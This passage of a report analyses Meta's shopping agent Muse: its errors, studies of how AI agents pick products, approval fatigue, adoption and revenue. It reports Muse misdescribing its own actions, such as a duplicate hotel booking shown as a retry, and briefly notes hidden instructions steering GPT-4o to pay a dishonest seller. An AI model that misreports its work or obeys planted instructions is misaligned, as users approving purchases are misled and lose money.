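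If so, the software may have worked as designed, and the design was bad. Robb thought he was letting Muse answer questions about a keyboard, but its answers led to a price, an address and a visitor. The approval step for purchases could not have protected him, because he wasn't paying for anything.

Muse also has trouble with phone calls, such as asking a shop whether an item is in stock or getting quotes from several contractors. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reported for Reuters that Meta had switched on a feature for half its employees in which contract workers quietly placed some of the calls. Internal posts suggested that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, from an unspecified "lower percentage" for AI. The AI's calls failed partly because people hung up on it. One employee said his insurance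 company did so whenever it heard that the caller was AI.

Employees worried that callers would receive private information, and one found that a contractor had made a racist reference during his call. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, also quotes an employee who feared coverage along the lines of "their AI is not good enough so they still need humans". A Meta vice president conceded starting the test without proper disclosures "was a miss", and the company rolled the feature back. Its spokesperson said Meta would release it only when it was ready and with disclosures. The posts describe a test on employees, so they don't show whether contractors also made calls for the public.

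These stories show that Muse can be wrong about what it has just done, which is a problem for users who rely on its messages to decide what to approve. They don't show how often Muse fails, because millions of people have set it up and hardly anyone writes to a newspaper about a purchase that went right.

### How agents choose between products

An agent can complete a purchase and still choose badly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to test what agents pick and why. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to put one in the basket for a shopper with no particular requirements. The products ranged from toilet paper to washing machines, with details taken from Amazon. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and badges to measure how each change affected the agent's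 choice.

The agents followed simple instructions well, and the newest models almost never failed when told to stay within a budget or pick a given colour or brand. The agents were less reliable at spotting a small advantage. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model from Anthropic, missed a 1% discount more than 63% of the time.

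The table takes a product that an agent would choose 10% of the time and gives its new chance after one change:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop adds an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| The shop adds a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| The average rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Penalizing sponsored products may be reasonable, and people worried about paid recommendations would probably approve. Favoring products because of their position on the page is harder to defend. With eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if that product moved to the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview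 of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a model update could shift a shop's sales overnight even if the shop changed nothing.

Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. The rewrite had no clear effect in three-quarters of cases but produced large gains in the rest, including 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover.

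People also favour products that appear at the top of the page or carry trust badges. The researchers didn't run the same test on humans, so the results don't show that agents choose worse than their owners would. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) gives a reason to worry more about the agents. Human shoppers make different mistakes from one another, while copies of one agent all make the same mistake, so a seller can use a trick that works on one copy against all of them.

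Shoppers can partly protect themselves by making specific requests. The main experiment used a deliberately vague request. When the researchers told the agents to prioritise price, price had a much stronger effect on their choices and the "Overall Pick" badge had a weaker one.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by a team mostly from Microsoft, in which AI agents acted for both sides. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant meal or a contractor, and businesses' agents answered their questions and made offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

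The researchers scored each deal by subtracting the price from what the order was worth to the customer. An order with everything she asked for was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants tacos from a restaurant with parking, and tacos cost $12 on average. If her agent buys them for $10 at a restaurant with parking, she gains $24 minus $10, or $14. If the restaurant has no parking, she loses the $10.

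When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gains for customers. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by about 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

A likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and in many cases almost never chose the third. A business in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

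Muse mostly buys at posted prices and rarely haggles with a seller's agent, so this result may not carry over directly. If Muse had the same habit, it might propose the first acceptable size 8 raincoat it found and stop looking. Sellers could also fool some agents much more easily than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick, including fake awards and hidden instructions, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send every payment to the dishonest business.

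### Tests from 2026

Newer work has mostly refined these findings. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a seller could charge by adding a persuasive sentence to a product's description. They showed AI models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sentence to one description, such as "Only a few left in stock" or a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

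When prices were equal, six of the added sentences or rewordings each led the models to choose the favoured product at least 95% of the time, but they were worth anywhere from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. With the strongest, a seller could charge about $121 for headphones and still win half the sales against an identical $100 pair. A claim about popularity carries some information, so paying a little more because of it can be reasonable, but 21% is a lot to pay for a sentence the seller wrote.

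The study ran 113,472 trials, but its main model was GPT-4o, which was already old. None of these three experiments tested Muse Spark, the model behind Muse. Today's best agents probably miss fewer bargains, since errors fell quickly from one model to the next in the 2025 shop. They may still be swayed by position and badges, because newer models still had strong preferences about both.

Long shopping lists are harder for agents than single items. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test of shopping agents, success rates ranged from 65% to 91% when the customer clearly described one item, and from 49% to 76% when the customer wanted several. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight agents, built on models that anyone can download, on 100 shopping tasks each. They ended with exactly the right basket in 30% to 57% of the tasks. One tended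 to do too little, while another found most of what the customer wanted but also bought extra items. Free models are usually weaker than the ones big companies sell, so these success rates are a poor estimate for Muse, but the kinds of error are more informative.

### Approving without reading

Muse's main safeguard against all this is asking before it pays. Kantra (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust Muse*, shares the worry of Meta's executives that people will approve requests by reflex. She cites Anthropic's figure for Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, whose users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic calls the danger "approval fatigue".

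A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests are bad. A careful user rejects those 70 and approves 93%. A careless user who rejects 7% at random also approves 93%, but lets about 65 of the bad requests through. Anthropic evidently thinks that inattention is real, but its figure doesn't measure how many bad requests users approve, whether for code or for purchases.

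People may well be more careful with purchases. A programmer may face dozens of approval requests in an afternoon, many of them for technical commands whose consequences are hard to picture, while a shopper might get two or three a week. The shopper also sees a price, which she can judge without understanding how Muse works, and she knows the money is hers. Link's fingerprint or face scan might slow her down a little too, although people who unlock their phones that way many times a day may barely notice it.

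But checking the price won't reveal a mistake if the price still looks right, as with a wrong size or a second hotel booking presented as a retry.

Seeing prices can lead people to choose badly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who pay too much attention to whatever stands out. Suppose a $60 raincoat is worth $100 to a parent. Next to a flimsy coat, its quality stands out, so she buys it and comes out $40 ahead. If an AI assistant instead offers her a shortlist with the same coat at $58 and a middling one that costs $45 and is worth $80 to her, the price difference stands out. She buys the middling coat and comes out $35 ahead, when the better coat would have left her $42 ahead.

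An agent that picks one product and asks for approval, as Guo and colleagues say Muse does, avoids that trap. But they assume the agent knows exactly what the shopper wants and always picks the best product for her. The experiments with real models suggest that this assumption is too optimistic.

An AI can still sway shoppers who make the final decision themselves. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose eBooks. An AI that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored books got many more people to pick them than ordinary placement in search results did. When people were offered a dollar in exchange for their book, those who had talked to the AI were not clearly more likely to accept. Either the persuasion did them little harm or they didn't notice the harm, and in both cases they would presumably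 have tapped Allow to approve the purchase.

Approval probably works best for single, expensive items, where the price justifies a careful check and there is only one thing to check. Grocery orders are much harder to check. In a $140 order with forty items, a $3 mistake hardly changes the total, and only someone who reads all forty lines will notice that the bin bags are the wrong size.

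## What people have done with Muse since launch

Muse's first three months provide some data on what people do with it, whereas polls and experiments record what people say they would do. Nearly all the figures come from Meta, which chooses what to publish, or from Sensor Tower, which estimates how many people download and open apps.

### The first 10 million

Muse started slowly, but three days after launch Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* that it had reached second place in Apple's App Store. It took first place within ten days, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). On 22 September it was ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. The chart mostly reflects recent downloads, so Muse could lead it while far more people were using ChatGPT, which many had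 installed long before.

*Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Muse more than 5 million times by 1 October, a pace only 23 apps had ever matched. According to Meta's internal data, reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than 4 million people used Muse each week, and more than 3 million of them prompted it at least once. So roughly a quarter of weekly users didn't prompt it that week. Some were probably checking on jobs they had already given it, since Muse keeps working after the user closes the app.

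Muse then became the 12th app ever to reach 10 million American downloads within 40 days, according to Sensor Tower data cited in *Meta's Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days* (Mendes, 2026). The count runs to about 18 October, three days before Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's own figures to stock market analysts.

### What Zuckerberg told analysts

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, lists the main claims from the call on 21 October:

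- More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse.
- About a quarter of them used it daily.
- Shopping was the most common use.
- The average purchase was over $200.
- Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

Reporters described the 10 million figure differently. Osmonbekov's headline refers to people using Muse, but the article refers to people setting it up. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) also says that they set up accounts. *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports 10 million downloads, but also quotes Zuckerberg, from Meta's transcript, referring to "people who have set up Muse".

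The safest reading is therefore that Meta's number counts people who set Muse up. That differs from downloads, because someone can download the app and give up when it asks for a Gmail login, or set Muse up in WhatsApp without downloading anything. Sensor Tower's independent count of American downloads reached 10 million at about the same time, which makes Meta's number easy to believe.

The daily figure also changed slightly when people repeated it. According to the transcript, about 25% of people who have set Muse up use it "on any given day". That could mean that the same 2.5 million people use it every day and the other 7.5 million have stopped, or that all 10 million use it about twice a week. The actual pattern is presumably somewhere in between, but this percentage alone isn't enough to determine where.

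Fast growth raises a figure like this, because everyone who sets up an app uses it that day. The effect is probably small here. Sensor Tower estimates that people downloaded Muse about 260,000 times a day in its first 30 days, according to *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界. If that many people were new on a typical day in October, they made up about a tenth of the 2.5 million.

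### What counts as shopping

Shopping can be the most common use of Muse even if most users don't buy anything through it. Radochia, the reviewer who had Muse scan eBay for vintage electronics twice a day, presumably counts as a keen shopping user, but he was unsure about letting AI make purchases. If many users are like him, Meta's claim fits the polls well. In YouGov's December survey, 65% of Americans trusted AI to compare prices and 14% trusted it to place orders.

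Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, writes in its summary of the call that more than a quarter of users were placing orders through Muse. That would be at least 2.5 million buyers. If each had made one purchase of $200, they would have spent $500 million in six weeks.

This claim is doubtful because Osmonbekov, Veiga and Hutchinson all covered the same call and none of them mentions it, though it would be more striking than most of the facts they chose. Wallstreetcn may have misheard a remark about the share of tasks that involve shopping. It gives the 25% figure for daily use separately, so it did not simply confuse buyers with daily users.

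According to the same summary, Plaid, whose software connects apps to people's bank accounts, told Meta that it had never seen such an active connection. If so, many Muse users have shared their bank data, whereas 72% of the people in the Vogue Business survey would not share card details. But letting Muse read a bank balance is different from letting it spend the money, and Wallstreetcn does not report how many accounts were connected.

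### How a few flights could produce a $200 average

The average of more than $200 could come from many small orders and a few large ones, so it doesn't show that people usually trust Muse with serious money. For example, if 88 of 100 purchases were $54 raincoats and the other 12 were $1,300 family flight bookings, the average would be about $204, but the median (the middle purchase by price) would be $54.

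Muse books travel, so travel bookings could realistically have raised the average purchase amount. Mistakes could raise it too. One reporter ended up with two bookings for the same hotel stay, which might count as two purchases of over $400 each unless Meta removes cancelled orders.

Another possible explanation is that people save Muse for expensive purchases because those take the longest to research. People rarely need help reordering toilet paper, but comparing twenty washing machines can take an evening.

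Either way, the $200 is consistent with what people told pollsters about spending limits. In the YouGov and Visa survey, 81% of likely users would not want AI to spend more than $100 without authorization. Muse asks for authorization every time, so those people could approve a $1,300 booking without contradicting their answer.

The story about Stripe is better evidence that people were buying, because it means purchases hit a limit within days. Zuckerberg said the volumes were "above what any of us expected". He didn't specify how far Stripe raised the limits, and it isn't clear from Osmonbekov's account whether they applied to each shopper or to all Muse purchases together. Use in the first week was also very low by later standards. Sunil estimated just over 83,000 downloads on American iPhones in the first three days. Companies tend to set low limits for a new way of paying, so a fairly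 small number of enthusiasts could have reached them.

### Figures that would settle more

The press accounts of the call leave out most of what one would need to judge how people shop with Muse:

- The number of buyers and the number of purchases. Without one of these, nobody can work out how much people have spent.
- Repeat purchases. A first purchase may be an experiment, but a second suggests that the first went well.
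- The median price, and how much of the spending was on travel.
- Refunds, returns and disputes.
- How often users deny a purchase that Muse proposes.
- Purchases that went through without approval. Muse's design should keep these at zero, and a count of complaints would show whether it does.

Data on repeat purchases would probably be the most informative. Suppose people made a million purchases through Muse in the first six weeks. If 900,000 different people made them, nearly all of them had bought only once and few had come back yet. If 200,000 people made five purchases each, a smaller group had already formed a habit. The average price could be the same in both cases.

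The share of proposals that users deny would also help show whether people approve by reflex. If users turned down one proposal in five, they would clearly be checking at least some of them. A rate of one in 500 would be harder to interpret, because either Muse chooses very well or hardly anyone reads what it proposes.

### Who keeps using it

Retention is the share of people who still use an app a given time after they first used it. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse's was "off to a strong start". Hutchinson's article on the call notes that Sensor Tower's data showed a significant dip in retention. The later article by 金融界 has figures from Sensor Tower and the bank Morgan Stanley, including a comparison with Facebook:

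| Time since first use | Muse, early figure | Muse, by 4 December | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 73% | 73% | Not given |
| 3 days | 40% | 51% | Not given |
| 7 days | 30% | 45% | 43% |
| 14 days | 23% | 37% | 38% |

The early seven-day figure dates from 20 September, when Muse had been out for only 12 days, so the early 14-day figure must be from a later date.

In the early data, fewer than a third of people were still using Muse after a week. That is modest for an app then at the top of the App Store, and it suggests that many people installed Muse out of curiosity.

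Zuckerberg instead compared Muse with Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, saying Muse was at "more than twice the level that Threads started at". Wallstreetcn applies this to retention, which makes more sense than applying it to user numbers. Threads was notorious for how quickly its first users drifted away, so doubling its retention isn't a very demanding standard. Osmonbekov quotes the comparison straight after the number of people who had set Muse up, as if it were about users, but that can't be right, since Threads gained 100 million sign-ups in its first five days in 2023.

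By December, Muse's retention was about as good as Facebook's. That is impressive because many people who install Facebook today presumably already have an account and are only changing phones.

The reason for the rise is less clear. Muse got better at shopping in that time, as Meta added Shop Pay and direct connections to some retailers. But the people being measured also changed. The figure for 20 September can only cover those who installed Muse in its first five days, a small group that probably included many journalists, investors and people who try every new app. By early December Muse had expanded from the United States, Canada and the UK to Japan, Singapore, Mexico, Australia and Brazil, and about 70% of new downloads came from outside the United States. Retention could have risen because new users in countries such as Brazil liked Muse, even if Americans liked it no more than before.

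The recent growth in Muse downloads has come mostly from opening in new countries. Downloads averaged about 510,000 a day in the 30 days to early December, nearly double the 260,000 a day of the first 30 days. But 70% of the recent downloads came from abroad, which leaves about 153,000 a day in America. Nearly all of the early downloads must have been American, since the only other country was Canada, which joined on 18 September. American downloads have therefore probably fallen by about 40%. That is normal for an app once the keenest people have it, and it doesn't mean that Americans are giving Muse up.

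Morgan Stanley estimates that more than 700 million people are online in the eight countries, a figure that 金融界 reports in its headline as the number of users Muse covers. The two 30-day averages imply about 23 million downloads, and the four weeks between them probably bring the total to around 30 million. That would be about 4% of the 700 million, including people who downloaded Muse but never set it up.

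These retention figures count everyone who keeps using Muse, whether they open it every morning to read a summary of their email or buy all their groceries through it, so the figures don't show how many people use it to buy things.

### Whether use contradicts the surveys

Muse's success looks embarrassing for the pollsters. CBS News began its report by saying that many shoppers have decided the future "looks like Muse". Eleven days earlier, Fortune's headline had suggested the opposite.

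The sizes of the groups remove most of the conflict. The United States and Canada have about 300 million adults between them. The table applies some of the polls' percentages to that number, which is only a rough guide, since the pollsters surveyed different countries and asked about different things:

| Group | Share | Number of adults in the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Would outsource shopping to an agent (Vogue Business) | 31% | 93 million |
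| Would give AI full autonomy to buy (Ipsos, February) | 15% | 45 million |
| Trust AI to place orders (YouGov, December) | 14% | 42 million |
| Would let an agent choose and pay (Accenture) | 9% | 27 million |
| Had set up Muse by 21 October | About 3% | 10 million |
| Used Muse on a given day | Under 1% | 2.5 million |

Accenture's 9%, the lowest result in any of the ten surveys, still represents more than twice as many people as the 10 million who had set Muse up. All 10 million could therefore come from the minority who said they were willing, without anyone who said no having changed their mind.

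Muse's early users chose to try it, so they very likely come mostly from the minority of consumers willing to let an AI spend their money. YouGov found that people who use AI every day are far more willing to let it act without oversight than people who never use it, and daily users are also the people most likely to install a new AI agent in its first weeks. Their use of Muse is therefore a poor guide to what everyone else would do with it. The average purchase reflects an even narrower group, because it excludes everyone who set Muse up but decided not to buy anything with it.

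People who shop with Muse approve their purchases, so its usage numbers can't refute the polls about full delegation, even if 100 million Americans shopped this way every week.

But more use would count against the broad version of the claim in Fortune's headline. If roughly half of adults regularly bought things through agents that ask before purchasing, it would no longer make sense to say most people are unwilling to let AI spend their money.

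The usage figures don't confirm the surveys either, because the 3% doesn't show that the other 97% refused. Six weeks after the launch, many of them had probably never heard of Muse, and others may have been meaning to try it.

### The case that reluctance fades

Optimists about Muse could accept all of this and still expect the polls to be proved wrong in a few years, on the view that a 2026 poll about AI agents mainly measures how strange the idea still sounds. People are often bad at predicting how they will feel about something they haven't tried, and more than half of Vogue Business's respondents had never used AI to shop for clothes or beauty products. Many people were once afraid to type a card number into a website, and most now do it routinely.

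Some of the evidence from Muse suggests that consumers' reluctance can be overcome. People were buying within days of the launch, despite whatever they might have read about Meta, and retention improved as the product improved. If one mistake were enough to put most people off, as experiments on algorithm aversion might suggest, Muse should be losing users faster than Facebook, because it sometimes books the same hotel twice. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, told CBS News that Muse was not a tipping point but "an important part of the journey". He expects more people to hand over tedious jobs such as comparing deals across sites and tracking down products, both of which people already trusted AI to do.

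One fear about paying online was that thieves would steal shoppers' card numbers. That fear became less important partly because somebody else usually bore the loss. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, and card companies often waive even that. Shoppers could buy online without believing that websites were safe, once they learned that they could deal with a theft by calling the bank.

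Fear of card theft through Muse could fade in the same way. But with Link, users bear the loss if they end up with the wrong coat, so that fear should fade only if agents make fewer mistakes or a company agrees to pay for them. People who enjoy shopping may not change, since many still go to shops long after losing their fear of paying online.

The analogy also relies on a biased set of examples. People more easily remember technologies that the public distrusted and later adopted than ones it distrusted and kept ignoring, so a list of famous adoptions is little help in estimating the odds of another.

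Totals for Muse can't show that reluctance fades, because they don't show whether reluctant people changed their behaviour. A pollster could find out by re-interviewing people from an earlier survey. NORC interviewed 4,073 American adults for Consumer Reports in 2025. If about 3.3% of them had since set up Muse, the same share as 10 million out of 300 million, that would be around 136 people. A quarter of the original sample said nothing would make them comfortable with AI agents making financial decisions. If that answer was unrelated to whether people later set up Muse, about 34 of the 136 should come from this group. If only five did, the polls would have predicted behaviour well. NORC could then ask all 136 whether they had ever let Muse pay for anything.

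## Whether people will pay for Muse

People who let Muse pay for their shopping may still pay Meta nothing to use it. On 23 September, after Muse had topped the App Store, PYMNTS wrote that the harder questions were whether people trust it and whether anyone pays for it. Investors had already pushed Meta's shares up more than 11% in a single session. Meta spent $14 billion in 2025 to bring in Alexandr Wang and his team from Scale AI, and a year later it faced heavy pressure to earn money from their work, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Facing Pressure to Show It Can Monetize AI Creations* (2026).

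PYMNTS pointed to worries inside Meta about how Muse handles the sensitive data it needs. It also argued that Muse costs more to run than a chatbot and that Meta expects most users to stay on the free tier. Meta therefore relies on a $100 plan and on commissions from sellers, which few companies have tested, to cover the computing costs.

Meta agrees that Muse is expensive and that most people won't subscribe. PYMNTS's conclusion is a little too stark, because Meta also sells a $20 plan and its very profitable advertising business can cover Muse's losses for years. But PYMNTS was right that commissions matter most, as some arithmetic shows.

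### What people pay now

Muse is free up to 100 million tokens a week, and the paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month. A token is usually a word or part of one, so the free allowance is very roughly 75 million words. An agent uses tokens much faster than a chatbot does. To find one raincoat, Muse may read dozens of web pages and go back over its earlier work before each click.

Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users", and that subscriptions from heavy users help cover the computing costs. So a low number of subscribers wouldn't show that people dislike Muse or don't trust it with their money.

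No count of Muse subscribers appears to be public. Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) reports 15 million subscriptions and trials for Meta One, a separate service with better AI and extra features across Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Most of those 15 million can't have been paying for Muse, though the figure is easily mistaken for a count of its subscribers. Reuters published it a week after Muse launched, and people had downloaded Muse only about 5 million times by 1 October. Some of the 15 million were on trials and may not have been paying for anything.

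Meta One plans cost from $2.99 to $499 a month, according to *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (Bell, 2026). If all 15 million people paid the lowest price, Meta would get about $45 million a month, compared with the roughly $21 billion a month it gets from advertising.

ChatGPT is a better guide to what people will pay for an assistant. Its standard paid plan has cost $20 a month since 2023, and in late 2025 about one in twenty users paid for a plan. If Muse matched that rate, five of every 100 users would pay. With four on the $20 plan and one on the $100 plan, they would pay a total of $2,160 a year, or about $22 for each of the 100 users, before app store fees.

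Businesses may be more willing than consumers to pay. In late September Meta extended Muse to small firms, which could start a bigger contest for their spending, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Agentic Strategy Is Coming for the Main Street Back Office* (2026). A shop owner can compare $100 a month with the wages she would pay someone to do the same work. A parent who saves an hour shopping for a raincoat has no wage to compare with the price, and she may not put a dollar value on her free time at all.

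On 1 December, Meta also began selling the Muse Charm, a pocket-sized AI device, for $299 in the United States. Customers can buy it only through Muse, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Offers $299 Muse Charm Device via Muse App* (2026). Because buyers have no other option, Charm sales are a poor test of whether people would choose to buy other things through Muse. They could also raise Muse's average purchase value if Meta includes them.

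### How Meta plans to make money

Meta has usually built a large audience before trying to make money from it. On the October earnings call, the analyst Mark Mahaney asked whether it could afford to do that with something as expensive as Muse. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, Zuckerberg replied that Meta would start earning "somewhat sooner" than in its "normal playbook" because of the computing bill and the amount of shopping already under way.

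His opening remarks, in the transcript of Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), describe four sources of income:

- Fees on the transactions that Muse helps with, which he expects businesses to pay.
- Subscriptions from people who want the most advanced models or more tokens.
- Subscriptions from businesses that want extra features, or want their staff to use Muse at work.
- Better-targeted ads and posts across Meta's apps, for users who choose to connect Muse to them.

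The last of these has had too little attention. Meta promises to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, and letting users choose to connect the two needn't break that promise. But much would depend on how Meta asked. Many people would accept a prompt offering "better recommendations" without realising that they were letting advertisers benefit from their chats with Muse.

Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Muse is "very compute-intensive to run". He expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, partly by training smaller models to do what the largest ones can. He said this would let Muse become profitable once its income had grown, and that Meta's main business could pay for Muse's expansion until then.

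A tenfold gain in efficiency wouldn't necessarily reduce Meta's computing bill. Suppose, for illustration, that the average user costs Meta $50 a year in computing. Ten million users would cost $500 million. If the cost per user fell to $5, 100 million users would still cost $500 million, and a billion would cost $5 billion. Zuckerberg wants Muse to reach billions of people. Users may also give a better agent more to do, which would offset some of the savings.

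Besides computing, Meta pays for advertising. Sensor Tower estimates that promoting Muse took 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). The article gives no dollar amount, but these shares suggest that Meta paid for a good part of Muse's early growth.

Meta can afford this for now. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 40% to 20%, but it would have been about 35% without the $9.9 billion that Meta set aside for its settlement with the states. *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an AI-assisted translation of the earnings call from the Chinese finance site 东方财富网, includes the charge and also lists payments for other companies' AI among the reasons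 that costs rose.

Investment is a heavier burden. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on servers, data centres and other capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and in the third quarter it paid out $2.1 billion more in cash than it took in, as Osmonbekov reports. Muse is only one use for that equipment, but this is a bad time for Meta to add a popular product that loses money on each user.

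The third quarter included only 23 days of Muse, so its results can't show whether the plan is working. 东方财富网 concludes from the call that Meta's AI businesses might start adding revenue in 2027 and that large-scale income would take longer. PYMNTS's *Meta Puts All Its AI Eggs in the Muse Basket* (2026) is much more positive than its September article and says Meta "has found a winner in Muse". That is fair if judged by how many people use Muse, but the call included no figure for how much any of them pay.

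### How much shopping the fees would need

Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars" a year per American user, and that he expects Muse to earn even more over time. Later in his remarks, he clarified that he meant what the apps earn from people who already use Muse. These early adopters may be worth more to advertisers than the average American, so Muse may have to earn more than his first statement suggested. Almost all of the current money comes from Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps rather than from Muse.

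He didn't say how large the transaction fee would be. The following table illustrates, with made-up rates, what it would take to earn $300 a year per user from fees alone. The last column assumes that only a quarter of users buy anything, so each buyer has to make up for three people who don't.

| Fee | Purchases needed per user | Number of purchases at $200 each | Purchases needed per buyer, if a quarter of users buy |
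|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $15,000 | 75 | $60,000 |
| 5% | $6,000 | 30 | $24,000 |
| 15% | $2,000 | 10 | $8,000 |

According to the transcript, "more than a quarter" of people using Muse shop with it, at an average of over $200. This makes Wallstreetcn's report that more than a quarter of users were placing orders more credible than its absence from the American coverage suggested. However, Zuckerberg's phrase, "engaging in this", could include some people who browsed without buying.

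At 2%, each buyer would have to spend $60,000 a year through Muse, which is unrealistic for an ordinary household. That is 300 purchases of $200, or nearly six a week. At 5%, each buyer would still have to make ten $200 purchases a month.

EMARKETER's *MoonPay lands in ChatGPT's App Store for crypto transactions* forecasts that more than 85 million shoppers will spend $144.45 billion on retail purchases with AI's help in 2029. That is about $1,700 each, across every AI assistant they use. A 2% fee would bring in $34 per shopper, and a 5% fee would bring in $85. To get $300, Meta would need to take nearly 18%.

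How much sellers will pay depends heavily on what kind of business Muse turns out to be. They will expect to pay a few per cent, as they do for cards, if they see it as a way to take payment, but they may accept far more if they see it as a marketplace that finds them customers. Amazon takes around 15% from outside sellers in many categories. Travel could also help, since it falls outside EMARKETER's retail forecast but is included in Muse's $200 average, according to 东方财富网.

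Subscriptions can't fill the gap. Even if every user took the $20 plan, Meta would earn $240 a year from each, still short of $300. Zuckerberg's target seems to require high fees, much more shopping than EMARKETER expects, or a large contribution from advertising. He said it would take some time.

Meta could make a profit on much less. Fees of $34 would comfortably cover computing if it really cost $5 a year per user, but not if it cost $50. The planned cost cut may therefore matter more to Muse's survival than the comparison with Facebook and Instagram does.

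### Why reluctance matters more under fees

A subscriber pays the same $20 whether or not she lets Muse buy anything. She might use it only to sort her email and compare raincoats, and never give it a card. A subscriber who gives Muse little to do is more profitable for Meta because she costs less to serve.

If Meta relies on purchase fees, it earns nothing from a user until she completes a purchase. A user like Radochia, who had Muse scan eBay but was unsure about letting it buy, can run two searches a day on the free tier at Meta's expense without bringing in a fee. The polls suggest there are many such people, since far more Americans trust AI to compare prices than to place orders. They are more willing to give Muse the searches Meta pays for than the purchases that would cover that expense.

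Before OpenAI gave up on its own checkout, ChatGPT users clicked the buy button less than 1% of the time, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT pivots to third-party apps in checkout retreat*, compared with purchase rates of 3% to 4% in ordinary online shopping. HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity company, estimated that Muse accounted for about 70% of AI agents' activity on retail sites at the peak of the late-November sales (Prior, 2026, *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*). But an agent earns no commission on visits that don't lead to a purchase, so high traffic can hide the same reluctance to buy.

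Meta could still collect something if the parent finds a coat with Muse and then pays on the shop's own site. Shops have long paid websites for sending them customers who go on to buy, and Zuckerberg spoke of fees on transactions that Meta helps to "facilitate", which is broad enough to cover such referrals. Meta would have to persuade the shop to track the sale and credit it to Muse.

Meta also doesn't need users to delegate fully, because a purchase earns the same fee whether or not the user approves it first. It can therefore earn fees despite the strong dislike of unapproved buying that the surveys found. Large purchases help. At 2%, one $1,300 flight booking brings in $26, about as much as 24 raincoats at $54 each, and hardly anyone would mind being asked to approve a flight.

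Approvals would become more of a nuisance if Meta tried to reach its target through frequent small orders. Each request gives the user a chance to reconsider, and Meta loses a fee whenever she abandons a purchase. A company that relies on fees therefore has more reason than one that relies on subscriptions to make approval quicker and easier, and eventually to offer to stop asking. Forestell of Visa described the same future, and the users most worried about losing control of their spending would have the most to fear from it.

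Paying for Muse may not ensure that it works for the subscriber, though people who distrust Meta's motives might prefer to pay for that reason. Zuckerberg's remarks leave open whether Meta will also collect fees from sellers when a subscriber buys something. If it does, Meta will have the same reason to make Muse favour shops that pay, even when the user is paying $100 a month.

### Who bears a fee charged to sellers

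Meta can't easily charge every shop. Where Muse has a direct connection to a seller, or to a company such as Shopify that acts for many sellers, Meta can agree on a fee with them in advance. Where Muse fills in a web form with a single-use virtual card, the shop has made no such agreement. Shops that accept Link already have a relationship with Stripe, which could in principle collect a fee for Meta, but the shops would presumably want a say first.

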